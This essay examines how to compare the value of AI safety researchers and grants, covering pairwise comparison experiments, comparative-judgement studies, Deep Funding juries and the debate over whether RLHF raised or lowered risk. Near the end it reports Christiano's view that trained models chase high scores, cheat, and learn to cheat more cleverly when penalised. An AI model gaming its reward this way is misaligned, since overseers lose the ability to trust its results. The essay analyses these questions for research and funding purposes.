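Shared errors are less of a problem, because they raise or lower every estimate together and so don't favor any one applicant. Suppose a funder compares 30 equally good applicants, using estimates with the same uncertainties as those for Ines and Tom. Luck in each applicant's own factors will typically make the winner's estimate about four times too high, on top of any error that all the estimates share. If all the uncertainty were independent, the winner's estimate would typically be about 90 times too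 high. A funder who corrects as if all the uncertainty were independent will therefore overcorrect.

Making the right correction requires knowing how much of the variation between estimates is real. A charity evaluator can sometimes learn this from trials. GiveWell multiplies the measured benefit of treating children for parasitic worms by 0.13, largely because the evidence that treatment raises incomes comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal reports that GiveWell doesn't correct separately for the optimizer's curse and relies partly on such adjustments and on close scrutiny of its leading options. titotal also argues that replacing the calculation with a gut feeling doesn't help, because gut feelings contain errors too, and choosing the applicant who feels most promising selects for those errors.

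## What happened when researchers were asked to compare

Uncertainty shared by two estimates cancels out in their ratio, but somebody still has to judge the ratio. Nuño Sempere, of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, ran two experiments in 2022 to see how well people do this. *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* describes the March experiment, in which six researchers each spent an hour or two comparing 15 pieces of research, ranging from a comment on the EA Forum to the paper in which Claude Shannon founded information theory.

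### Turning ratios into one scale

Participants used an app that showed them two works at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other. The app chose the pairs by merge sort, a procedure that builds a ranking by merging short sorted lists into longer ones. For 15 works, it needs at most 45 of the 105 possible comparisons. Merge sort can't produce a cycle in which A ranks above B, B above C and C above A, so a participant's answers could be inconsistent only in the sizes of the ratios.

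To get a single scale, Sempere gave one work a value of 1 and measured the others against it. He chose a paper on variants of Goodhart's law, which he thought was very good and near the middle of the range. Often several chains of comparisons led from a work to this reference. In Sempere's illustration, there are three ways to get from work B to the reference A:

- The longest chain goes through two other works, with ratios of 3, 2 and 10, which makes B worth 60.
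- Another goes through one other work, with ratios of 5 and 4, which makes B worth 20.
- The direct comparison gives a ratio of 25.

The final value is the geometric mean of the three results:

value of B = (60 × 20 × 25)^(1/3) ≈ 31

Sempere used only chains that run steadily up or down the ranking. Averaging them produces a usable number even when someone's answers conflict, so the separate chains are worth checking too.

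### Similar orders, very different ratios

The six researchers ranked the works fairly similarly, with some exceptions. For example, Linch Zhang valued a forum question he had written more highly than the others did, although his estimate for another of his own pieces was at the low end of the group.

They agreed much less on the ratios. For Fin Moorhouse, the most valuable work was worth about 126,000 times as much as the least valuable, a range of 5.1 orders of magnitude. For Gavin Leech, the range was 12.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 4 trillion. The average range across participants was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

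A moderate disagreement about each step is enough to produce this gap. A list of 15 works has 14 steps from bottom to top. If the steps were equal, Moorhouse would rate each work 2.3 times as valuable as the one below it, and Leech 7.9 times. Two people who differed this way over a single pair might not think they disagreed much, but over 14 steps the difference grows to a factor of about 30 million.

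Participants also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin rated one work twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. These ratings imply that the first work was 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but when he compared those two directly in the app, he said 33 times.

The discrepancy among the four answers is a factor of 12. If their errors were independent and of the same typical size, we would expect a discrepancy like this when each answer is off by a factor of about 3.5. Leech tried hard to be consistent and mostly was, but one of his ratios came out as 10 when calculated one way and 50,000 when calculated another. Sempere picked these cases to illustrate the problem, so they are probably worse than average.

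Sempere had hoped to combine the group's answers into a standard unit of research value, which forecasters could use to predict how the group would rate new projects. The results made him doubt that either the individual or the combined estimates were good enough. He also noted that the participants had spent little time on the task, and that some were unsure whether "value" meant counterfactual value or Shapley value, which can give different ratios.

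### Nine AI safety grants

In September 2022 Sempere published a more careful version, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. It covered nine grants that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had made to reduce risks from AI. Four of the six participants had also taken part in March. This time Sempere specified that they should estimate the counterfactual value of each grant, judged with hindsight, and he let them answer with ranges.

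Each participant made one set of estimates with the app and another with a tree. In the tree, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, and then compared the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work.

Sempere was very surprised that, for the same person and grant, the two methods often produced 90% intervals that did not overlap. This happened in 19 of 45 cases (nine grants for each of the five people who used both methods). The most consistent participant had one such case and the least consistent had six.

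A good 90% interval misses the true value 10% of the time, so two of them should both contain it, and therefore overlap, at least 80% of the time. At most 20% of the pairs should fail to overlap, but 42% did. The 45 cases aren't independent, because one odd answer can shift several of a participant's grants at once, but the participants were probably still much too confident in their ratios. Sempere also thought the intervals were too narrow, though he suspected that some people were giving ranges for the grants' expected value instead of their actual value.

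This weakens the case for comparisons. The calculation for Ines and Tom assumed that a colleague knew how uncertain each person's own factor was. If the colleague's interval for the ratio is too narrow, the comparison will look more certain than it is, even though the shared factor cancels correctly.

### Agreement after an hour's discussion

After seeing their two sets of results, participants gave a best guess. About a month later they discussed the grants for an hour and then divided roughly 100 units of value among them. Sempere found these final estimates fairly concordant. For the grant to GovAI, the six intervals were:

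- 0.1 to 1,000
- 48 to 90
- −16 to 54
- 41 to 124
- 23 to 233
- 20 to 180

All six intervals overlap, as Sempere says, but they share only the values between 48 and 54. The widest interval spans four orders of magnitude and would overlap with almost any estimate. One participant thought the grant might have done harm, while another was confident that it had produced at least about half the total value.

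Sempere suggests that the participants may have converged because they learned the same facts from each other and rationally came to agree, or because they gave in to social pressure and groupthink. He adds that deferring to others can improve a group's estimate if the group correctly identifies who knows most about a grant. He regards the convergence as weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

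Even that may be slightly generous, because everyone had received the same briefing, which included some of Sempere's own opinions. Participants also accidentally gave averages before the discussion and medians afterwards. A few extreme possibilities can greatly raise an average but hardly affect a median, so the later figures might have looked more alike even if nobody had changed their mind. Sempere suggested having a separate group estimate the same grants independently. If that group also came to agree, but on different ratios, that would suggest social pressure.

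The whole exercise took between 20 and 40 hours, or about 3 to 5 hours per grant. Sempere estimated that one or two people, possibly fewer, working full time could evaluate every grant in effective altruism this way.

He nevertheless recommends slower methods for important decisions, in particular writing out how a grant is supposed to reduce risk and estimating each step. He would keep quick comparisons for minor decisions and for finding where people disagree. His own estimate for GovAI inadvertently supports this preference, because the written steps let readers find its arithmetic errors.

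Sempere is doubtful about asking people for quick ratios, but he still thinks ratios may be a good format for recording values, however people arrive at them.

### Thurstone and Bradley–Terry

Psychologists have been building scales from comparisons for about a century, usually by asking judges only which of two items is better, a simpler question than Sempere's.

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of how such choices come about. A judge's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve around the item's typical value. The judge picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the impressions of A and B vary independently and by the same amount, σ, then:

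P(A chosen over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / (σ√2)]

Here μ_A and μ_B are the typical impressions of A and B, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If μ_A is one σ above μ_B, the judge will choose A about 76% of the time.

Most researchers now use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives similar results with simpler mathematics. Each item has a positive score, and:

P(A chosen over B) = a / (a + b)

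If A's score is 3 and B's is 1, judges should choose A 75% of the time. In practice, researchers start with the choices and use a computer to find the scores that make those choices most likely. Judges don't have to compare every pair. If they usually choose A over B and B over C, researchers can use the model to estimate how often they would choose A over C.

A score of 3 for A and 1 for B means only that judges choose A three times as often as B, not that A is three times as valuable. For example, if everyone can see that one rod is slightly longer than another, they will all choose the longer rod, and its score will be enormous even though the rods are nearly the same length.

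The scores equal the values only if judges have a particular level of skill. Suppose A is really three times as valuable as B, and that:

P(A chosen over B) = V_A^k / (V_A^k + V_B^k)

V_A and V_B are the true values, and k is larger for more discerning judges. Judges choose A 63% of the time when k = 0.5, 75% when k = 1, and 90% when k = 2. From the choices alone, we cannot distinguish a small difference judged well from a large difference judged poorly. To learn that Ines contributes three times as much as Tom, a funder therefore has to ask for ratios at some point, as Sempere did, and his participants disagreed about the ratios.

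### Marking essays by comparing them

The largest body of evidence on this method, known as comparative judgement, comes from education. An examiner's leniency or severity can affect the marks they give. When they only say which of two essays is better, their severity is another shared factor that cancels out, because it affects both essays equally.

The published reliability figures are high. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of 0.97. The usual statistic is scale separation reliability:

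SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD is the standard deviation of the scores, and MSE is their average squared error, as estimated from the model. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the average squared error is 0.4, the reliability is 3.6/4, or 0.9. Under the model, 90% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the essays.

A more direct check is to split the judges at random into two groups, build a scale from each group's choices, and correlate the two scales. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, calculated both the usual statistic and this correlation for 101 sets of comparisons. The median was 0.91 for the usual statistic and 0.79 for the split groups. The split-group figure is somewhat too low, because each group has only half the data. They recommend collecting ten comparisons per item, which would mean 3,500 comparisons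 for a field of 350 people.

Some of the highest reliabilities are misleading. Whitehouse and Pollitt used adaptive pairing, in which a computer uses the results so far to match essays that seem close in quality, because comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one provides little information. But Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can give a reliability above 0.8 even when the choices are random. This is probably because an essay that wins its early comparisons by luck then meets mostly other early winners. It rarely faces the essays at the bottom, which might have beaten it, so later comparisons don't correct its lucky lead.

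Researchers later tried adaptive and random pairing on the same 150 English essays. With adaptive pairing, the reported reliability was 0.97, which fell to 0.84 when they corrected it using a subset of essays in which judges had compared every pair. With random pairing, it was 0.72.

In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), Benton and Gallacher used the same essays to test accuracy, checking how well each set of scores predicted the pupils' results in other English assessments. The scores from random pairing had a much lower reported reliability than those from adaptive pairing, but predicted these results slightly better.

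Benton and Gallacher also asked whether comparing essays helps people judge them better. In another study, 17 examiners had given ordinary marks to all 150 essays. Benton and Gallacher turned these marks into artificial comparisons, counting an essay as the winner if the examiner had given it the higher mark. When analysed in the same way as the real comparisons, these predicted the pupils' other results about as well. Benton and Gallacher concluded that there is "nothing magical" about putting two essays side by side. The advantage of comparative judgement came from having many judgements of each essay and from the statistics used to combine them.

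Part of that advantage can be gained without comparisons. Adjusting ordinary marks for each examiner's severity eliminated adaptive comparison's advantage over a single mark and removed almost half of random comparison's. The comparisons also took about as long as having three examiners mark each essay, but predicted only as well as marks from two examiners.

Benton and Gallacher studied one kind of essay, so their result may not hold elsewhere. But it suggests that a funder could ask several advisers for absolute ratings of every applicant and correct for the advisers who rate everyone highly. This would remove much of the shared error that comparisons remove. Each adviser would need to rate many applicants, because the funder can't tell from one rating whether the adviser is generous or the applicant is good.

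Examiners also have an advantage over people estimating risk reduction because they have marked many similar essays and broadly agree on what a good one is. When judges have different standards, the usual reliability statistic can be too high, according to *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment*. More data may not help. In three of the studies that Kinnear and colleagues analysed, ordinary people compared samples of coffee, ice cream or pizza, and reliability stayed below 0.8 even with more than 100 comparisons for each sample, probably because people like different things.

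### Juries that divide money among software projects

A newer test is closer to grantmaking. Ethereum, a blockchain network, depends on thousands of pieces of free software, and an initiative called Deep Funding tries to work out how much funding each deserves. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta describe a system in which computer models and traders predict how a jury would value each piece of software. The jury compares only a sample of pairs. For each pair, a juror chooses the more valuable piece and says how many times as valuable it is as the other.

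kronosapiens (2025), a volunteer on the project, analysed 611 judgements from 51 jurors. Among Ethereum's direct dependencies, which are all important, two jurors who saw the same pair chose the same project 63% of the time. Among the much more varied software that those dependencies rely on, they agreed 89% of the time. Jurors tossing coins would agree 50% of the time.

Both figures come from small samples. The 63% is based on 60 pairs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 74%, so agreement on the direct dependencies may have been barely better than chance. The 89% is based on 28 pairs and has an interval of about 73% to 96%. It makes sense that jurors find it easier to compare very different projects, but funders usually need help choosing between applicants of similar quality.

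The project's designers had disagreed about whether jurors should spend five seconds or ten minutes on a pair. The typical juror took 2.8 minutes for direct dependencies and 1.3 minutes for the rest. Jurors who took longer rarely gave very different answers, and kronosapiens concludes that it may be better to collect more judgements faster. However, the data cannot show whether the quick answers were right.

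A funding formula needs the ratios too. Niemerg, who took over the collection of jury data, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* (2026) that the median juror in the trial called one project 5 times as valuable as the other. When he fitted a single set of values to all the answers, the median ratio was only 1.8. If two projects split a budget in proportion to their value, the better one would get 83% of the money at a ratio of 5 and 64% at a ratio of 1.8.

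Niemerg concludes that jurors exaggerated differences by a factor of roughly three, but disagreement about which project was better could also explain much of the gap. He reports that jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which project should rank higher. This implies that in a typical pair, about 72% of jurors would choose the more popular project and 28% would choose the other. If every juror said their choice was worth five times the other project, the opposing answers would partly cancel, and their geometric mean would be 5^(0.72 − 0.28), or about 2. The consensus ratio could therefore be close to 2 even if no juror exaggerated.

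One extreme answer can also have a large effect. A juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing Solidity programs. After Niemerg combined this rating with the other data, Solidity received about 25% of the funding. The juror could not see this result when answering and may not have wanted it.

Getting experts to take part was harder than any of this. Niemerg's improved app attracted about 50 people, of whom roughly 20 finished, and the best data came from sessions where an organiser sat with a software maintainer and talked through the choices. Comparisons have still been used to allocate funding. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* describes a round with $350,000 to allocate. In *The Pairwise Paradigm*, kronosapiens (2025) says that comparisons helped allocate over $100 million in an earlier programme run by Optimism, another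 blockchain project.

### Language models as judges

A language model can make thousands of comparisons, which would solve the recruitment problem if its judgements were good. Niemerg had a model imitate the ten most active jurors and found the results lacklustre. The simulated jurors tended to choose whichever project was listed as option A and to give "5 times" as the ratio, whatever the rest of the data implied.

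Niemerg then gave the model an existing set of scores for the projects and told it to disagree with them less than 10% of the time. This made its answers more consistent, but they mostly repeat the scores he supplied, so they add little independent evidence. Jurors now see the model's choice and ratio next to each pair. If jurors start to agree with each other more, it may be because they all saw the same suggestion.

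To compare smaller pieces of software, Niemerg had a model argue for each option in turn before deciding. The instructions suggested ratios of 2 to 5 for similar items and 1,000 to 10,000 for extreme cases. Whoever writes the instructions therefore largely decides in advance how far apart the best and worst items will be, a question on which Moorhouse and Leech differed by millions when they compared works. Maintainers who reviewed the results said that the model had found the three to five most important items in nearly every case. But they were correcting a list the model had already filled in, which is easier than making one and may have influenced their opinion.

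Other people have trained models to predict the jurors' choices. One entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* used patterns in the available comparisons to score all 98 projects, but complained that the information from jurors was even sparser and weaker than before. A good model of this kind can extend the jury's opinion to projects the jury never saw, but it will also extend the jury's mistakes.

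### Exchange rates between kinds of AI safety work

The studies so far compare similar things, such as essays with essays. A blogger tried the harder task of comparing different kinds of work by surveying readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking. The survey's unit was one extra technical researcher from a training programme like MATS, and 50 people gave usable answers.

The median respondent valued an AI journalist at slightly more than one technical researcher and a policy researcher at slightly less. The median answer equated a million dollars in the hands of a good grantmaker with eight technical researchers, or $125,000 per researcher. The answers varied widely. Separating the respondents by technical or policy experience, or giving more weight to the more experienced, made little difference to the medians.

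One reader found the results on public policy extremely implausible. They imply that making US policy on AI five percentage points better is worth about as much as 13 technical academics, or $8.1 million for a grantmaker. Others replied that some think tanks seem influential on budgets of a few million dollars, and that "five percentage points better" is too vague to argue about. Another reader, who knew the costs at MATS, said $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding one trainee to a group. That would suggest MATS is very good value, but the survey asked about a typical graduate, and the extra trainee may be weaker. The same reader thought the best and worst people who fit one of the survey's descriptions might differ in impact by a factor of more than 10,000.

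The survey's exchange rates are consistent with one another only because respondents compared everything with the same unit, so they had no chance to contradict themselves as Yagudin did. A few direct questions, such as how many journalists are worth one think tank, would have shown how much to trust the other answers.

80,000 Hours used to ask for a similar exchange rate. In its 2017 and 2018 surveys, it asked leaders of effective altruism organisations how much money would make up for losing a recent hire for three years. They often named more than a million dollars for senior staff. 80,000 Hours later warned against taking these figures literally. The leaders were estimating the value of people they had already found and trained, which is different from the amount they would pay to recruit one more person.

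### No known answer to check against

None of these studies tests whether people can judge who reduces existential risk more. Benton and Gallacher could compare essay scores with the same pupils' other results. Deep Funding treats its jury's opinion as the target, so it can measure how well a model predicts the jury but not whether the jury is right. Sempere's participants could check only whether their own answers were consistent and whether they agreed with each other. Six people could agree on every ratio and still be wrong if they shared a mistaken theory of what makes AI safe.

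Researchers could test how well people judge ratios by asking them about known risks, such as how many times as likely someone is to die from one cause as from another. Karger hopes to run a similar test for single probabilities. Testing ratios this way would show who exaggerates differences and whose intervals are too narrow, but not who understands AI safety.

Forecasts about research itself would come closer to testing these comparisons. Suppose a colleague thinks Ines contributes three times as much as Tom because other teams use her methods more. The colleague can predict how many teams will be using each person's methods in three years, and somebody can then count them. If the prediction is right, that part of the comparison has passed a test, but whether a team's use of the methods makes a catastrophe any less likely remains untested.

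## When the contribution may be harmful

Wide adoption of Ines's methods is good only if they make a catastrophe less likely. Someone can work hard on safety and still raise the risk, in which case D is negative.

Suppose a project will change the risk by 50 microdooms, and q is the probability that it changes it for the better. The expected reduction is:

50q − 50(1 − q) = 50(2q − 1)

This is 20 microdooms if q is 0.7, 5 if q is 0.55 and −5 if q is 0.45. For someone deciding whether to go ahead, a mistake about the size of the change in risk matters less than a mistake about q, because the size doesn't affect whether the project is better or worse than nothing. At q = 0.55, for example, the project averts an expected 2.5 microdooms if it changes the risk by 25, and 10 if it changes it by 100.

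Knowing the sign in advance would therefore be very valuable. If someone with a q of 0.55 could learn whether the project helps, and drop it if it doesn't, the expected reduction would rise from 5 microdooms to 0.55 × 50 = 27.5. Learning the exact size would not change the decision.

The benefit and the harm may also differ in size. A project that averts 50 microdooms if it goes well and adds 200 if it goes badly is worth doing only if q is above 0.8.

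Michael Dickens, in a comment on Hazem's post, called possible harm the biggest gap in the model. Hazem replied by suggesting a 90% chance that each doubling of staff lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. This would lower the expected reduction slightly, from 10% to 8% per doubling.

Another commenter, Mo Putera, pointed to a model by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, whose default settings are less optimistic. They give a small AI safety project a 96.4% chance of having no effect and, if it has one, a 70% chance that the effect is good. If good and bad effects are equally large, the project's expected benefit is 60% lower than it would be if every effect were good.

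### How safety work could raise the risk

The most common worry is that safety research speeds up AI. An AI system that reliably does what its users want is a better product, so it attracts customers and investment. Dangerous systems may then arrive before anyone knows how to make them safe. Dickens believes much past safety research did harm in this way. He thinks researchers should have done more theoretical work that does not directly help companies sell AI.

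Dickens is less sure about a second problem, that research on today's models may draw people away from long-term work. Suppose a researcher's project averts 5 microdooms but persuades two colleagues to give up projects that would avert 4 each for similar work that averts 1 each. Their switch means 6 fewer microdooms are averted, so the researcher's net contribution is −1 microdoom.

Safety work can also reassure people too much. If a monitoring technique halves the danger of each risky use of AI, but a company responds by allowing three times as many such uses, the total danger rises by about half.

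Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on the same post, wrote that the whole difficulty is getting the sign right, meaning whether the work helps or harms. He thinks that work on AI is rarely neutral, because even nonsense takes up attention, and that people who exaggerate their results encourage those who are desperate for signs of progress. He gave no data. His argument also assumes that some other work is useful, since nonsense does harm only if it takes attention away from something better.

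Dickens advised people not to start a career in AI safety unless they can explain why safety work has been harmful in the past and how they will avoid repeating that harm. He considered this more important than adjusting a model's inputs.

### The dispute over Christiano's work

The best-documented disagreement about whether one person's work raised or lowered existential risk concerns Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. Christiano wanted to align AI with human intentions, but the technique also makes chatbots more useful.

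In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his RLHF work from 2017 to 2020. His main argument is that researchers can do little to study the harder problems of alignment until they have implemented a basic solution and seen how it fails. More ambitious methods also use the same ingredients as RLHF. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge.

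Christiano did not think that RLHF had greatly accelerated AI. He argued that developers could get similar results by training models to imitate good answers, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it became commercially important. He also argued that holding back useful AI would make later progress faster and more abrupt, cancelling most of the benefit of the delay. In a footnote added later, he made a "wild" guess that all his work at OpenAI in those years, including early work on language models, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

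Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano published the post, disagreed. He wrote that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3, released in 2020, and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He compared the effect of ChatGPT to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI and attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were.

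Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first appeared. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added 2–5% to a total that large. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later without the release of ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the added money would go more directly into building general AI than most investment does, and because ChatGPT might have made the race much worse.

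These estimates measure only the harm. In the race model from the discussion of absolute estimates, dangerous AI has a 3% chance a year of arriving around the time that safety researchers finish their work. Bringing it forward by three days adds about 250 microdooms, and eight weeks adds about 4,600. In this model, Christiano's work lowered the risk if it brought the safety solution forward by more days than it did dangerous AI. Neither he nor Habryka estimated how many days of safety research RLHF had saved, so they could have agreed on how much it sped up dangerous AI and still disagreed about whether it raised or lowered the risk.

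Christiano would also object to counting every lost day equally. He expects researchers to do most of the useful safety work when they can study systems that are close to being dangerous. On that view, losing a week in 2018, when few people were working on safety, would do little harm if the later period isn't shortened.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic argued that Christiano's work made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and otherwise did harm by accelerating AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and in a different way matters a great deal, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His logic seems right. If someone else would have done the same work a year later, he contributed a year's worth of both the benefits and the harm, which makes his effect smaller but doesn't determine whether it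 was good or bad overall.

Christiano conceded that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime, because the methods that build on it turned out to need models about 100 times larger than he had expected. He also conceded that, in his view, the best argument for net harm concerned safety researchers' involvement in training language models in general.

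Habryka's view gained some support soon after the post, when Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, that it had apparently trained without RLHF. Sydney behaved so badly that Habryka called it "economically unviable". But another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it poorly, and that training it to imitate good answers would have worked much better. If so, Sydney's failure doesn't show how well the alternative to RLHF would have done.

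People still give RLHF much of the credit for ChatGPT. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton said that RLHF had made the public release of chatbots possible and given OpenAI a huge advantage over Google, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. Hinton's account is consistent with Habryka's view of the technique's commercial importance, but it doesn't establish how long OpenAI would have needed to find a substitute.

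There is also newer evidence about the benefits. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano argues that current training methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This fits both a 2023 objection, that RLHF hides problems without solving them, and Christiano's reply, that RLHF lets researchers produce realistic examples of the failures they need to study. More than three years of evidence have therefore not settled whether this work does more good than harm. But critics chose it because it was controversial, so most safety research may be easier to judge.

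### What negative values do to a ratio

A ratio of 3 could mean that one person averts 60 microdooms and the other averts 20, or that one adds 60 and the other adds 20. If the research that Ines and Tom do is harmful because it reassures companies too much, a colleague may be right that the ratio is 3, but Ines does three times as much damage as Tom. The ratio doesn't show whether the research helps or harms, or how large its effect is, because Ines and Tom share both factors and they cancel out.

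Two people can therefore agree on the ratio of two projects' effects but rank the projects in opposite order. Suppose projects A and B change the risk by 60 and 20 microdooms, and either both help or both do harm. An optimist gives a 70% chance that they help, and a pessimist gives 40%. The table shows the expected reduction in microdooms.

| | A | B | Ratio | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 24 | 8 | 3 | A |
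| Pessimist | −12 | −4 | 3 | Neither |

If the pessimist has to fund one of the projects, B is the better choice because it does less harm.

The ratio becomes even less useful when the signs are independent. If each project has a separate 70% chance of helping, both have the same sign 58% of the time, which gives a ratio of 3, and opposite signs 42% of the time, which gives −3. You can't tell from a ratio of −3 which project does the harm. The average ratio is about 0.5, which makes A look half as valuable as B, although A's expected value is still 24 and B's is still 8. If B's effect might be close to zero, the ratio can be enormous even when A's effect is ordinary.

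Negative values also disrupted the 2022 grants experiment, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. Sempere used a geometric mean to combine each participant's comparisons, as in his earlier experiment, and had not considered that some estimates could be negative. He reports that this "wrought havoc" on the combined results, particularly when the estimates for one grant had different signs.

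The geometric mean is unsuitable for combining estimates that may be negative or zero. The geometric mean of 4 and 9 is √36 = 6. For −4 and 9 it would be the square root of −36, which is not a real number. For −4 and −9 it is also 6, so two estimates of harm give a positive mean, which would indicate a benefit. A single zero makes the mean zero, however large the other estimates are.

The way participants entered their answers could also exclude harm without their noticing. The software's bell curves on a logarithmic scale give no probability to zero or negative values. The same is true of every calculation that adds up uncertainty in orders of magnitude, because zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm. Participants disagreed about how far the grants could have had negative value, and a list of positive ratios cannot show that disagreement.

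Keeping the joint distribution, which gives a value for every project in each possible scenario, fixes this. For the optimist, there is a 70% chance that A averts 60 and B averts 20, and a 30% chance that A adds 60 and B adds 20. From these we can calculate the expected value of each project, the difference between them, the chance that either does harm, and the ratio in each scenario. A relative value function can store all this if it returns the values themselves as well as their ratio.

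Once several people's estimates are in a common unit, a funder can combine them by taking the ordinary average within each scenario, because that average works for negative numbers.

### Cluelessness

So far, we have assumed that somebody could at least guess q. Some philosophers doubt that we can assign such a probability to the overall effects of our actions.

In 2000 James Lenman argued that the consequences of almost any act spread indefinitely, partly because small changes in people's lives affect who is born later. We can foresee only a tiny fraction of these consequences. If an act is right only when its total consequences are best, we are clueless about which acts are right.

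Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that many cases are less troubling than this. For example, when someone helps a stranger across the road, the unforeseeable effects of helping and of walking past are symmetrical, so they cancel in expectation. She used the term "complex cluelessness" for the harder cases, where we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. RLHF looks like such a case, since it may have helped researchers study alignment and may also have started a race.

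Imprecise probabilities, which represent a belief by a set of probabilities instead of one, can describe someone in this position. Suppose a funder considers the project that changes the risk by 50 microdooms and finds no reason to prefer any one value of q between 0.45 and 0.7 over another. The expected reduction then ranges from −5 to 20 microdooms. On a common rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. Doing nothing has a value of 0, which lies within that range, so the project is neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

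This does not mean that the two are equally good. If they were, any improvement to the project would make it better than doing nothing. But if the project averted one more microdoom under every value of q, its range would be −4 to 21. That range still includes 0, so the improved project would be better than the original but still not better than doing nothing.

Some comparisons therefore hold even when the sign is unknown, but a stable ratio is not enough to show which project is better. If project A changes the risk by 60 microdooms and project B changes it by 20, the ratio of A's effect to B's is exactly 3 throughout the same range for q. The difference between them runs from −4 to 16 microdooms, so neither project is better across the whole range.

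### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone are in this position about every choice they make, because their descriptions of the future are too vague. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers a future in which the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips and another in which it leaves humans 1% of the universe. One person might give these futures probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another might reverse them, with little evidence to decide between the two.

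There are also possibilities that nobody has thought of, and the ones people have thought of are a biased sample. For example, people who like to act may notice reasons why acting would help, and everyone's ideas depend on what they happen to read and whom they talk to.

DiGiovanni applies this to AI control, which means limiting the damage an AI system can do even if it is misaligned. The table shows one of the calculations, which divides possible futures into four kinds and multiplies the change in each kind's probability by its value.

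| Kind of future | Change in probability | Value, first case | Value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI settles space | −2 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans settle space | +1 point | 2 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans settle space | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect of the work | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

The two cases differ only in the value of a future under benevolent humans. In the second case, that future is worth less than one under misaligned AI, perhaps because the AI would think more carefully about its values or cooperate better. DiGiovanni acknowledges that the numbers are "pulled out of thin air", and argues that we have no grounds for a narrower range.

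This example is about the total value of the future, not D. Even if we count malevolent humans and "anything else" as catastrophes, the work lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms, in both cases. Estimating in microdooms avoids this part of the problem by assuming that preventing a catastrophe is good.

Another of DiGiovanni's calculations does affect D. It keeps the values of all four futures the same but assumes that the work raises the probability of an AI takeover by half a point instead of lowering it by the same amount. The work could do so by making AI companies complacent, for example. The total effect then changes from +0.0005 to −0.0045.

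Greaves and MacAskill reject this degree of pessimism in a passage that DiGiovanni quotes. They do not think any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how easily such efforts can backfire.

### The case for a best guess

Many people think we should still settle on a single best estimate. If the funder treats every value of q from 0.45 to 0.7 as equally likely, the average is 0.575 and the project averts an expected 7.5 microdooms, so it is worth doing. DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that the equal weights are themselves arbitrary. Other weights would give a different average, possibly one below 0.5, and the evidence does not determine which to use.

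The simplest reply is that we have to choose something, since doing nothing is also a choice. DiGiovanni accepts this but argues that being forced to choose gives us no reason to think one option has better consequences. Someone who works on AI safety without such a reason may be acting sensibly, but should not claim that the work does more good than harm in expectation.

A stronger objection is that refusing to compare options can lead to a clear loss. Suppose a funder has the improved project and considers neither version of the project better or worse than doing nothing. The funder may then swap the improved project for doing nothing, then swap doing nothing for the original project, and end up one microdoom worse off than at the start. DiGiovanni replies that this argument relies on the assumption that a choice should depend only on the options still open. A funder who rejects that assumption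 can remember having given up the improved project and refuse the second swap.

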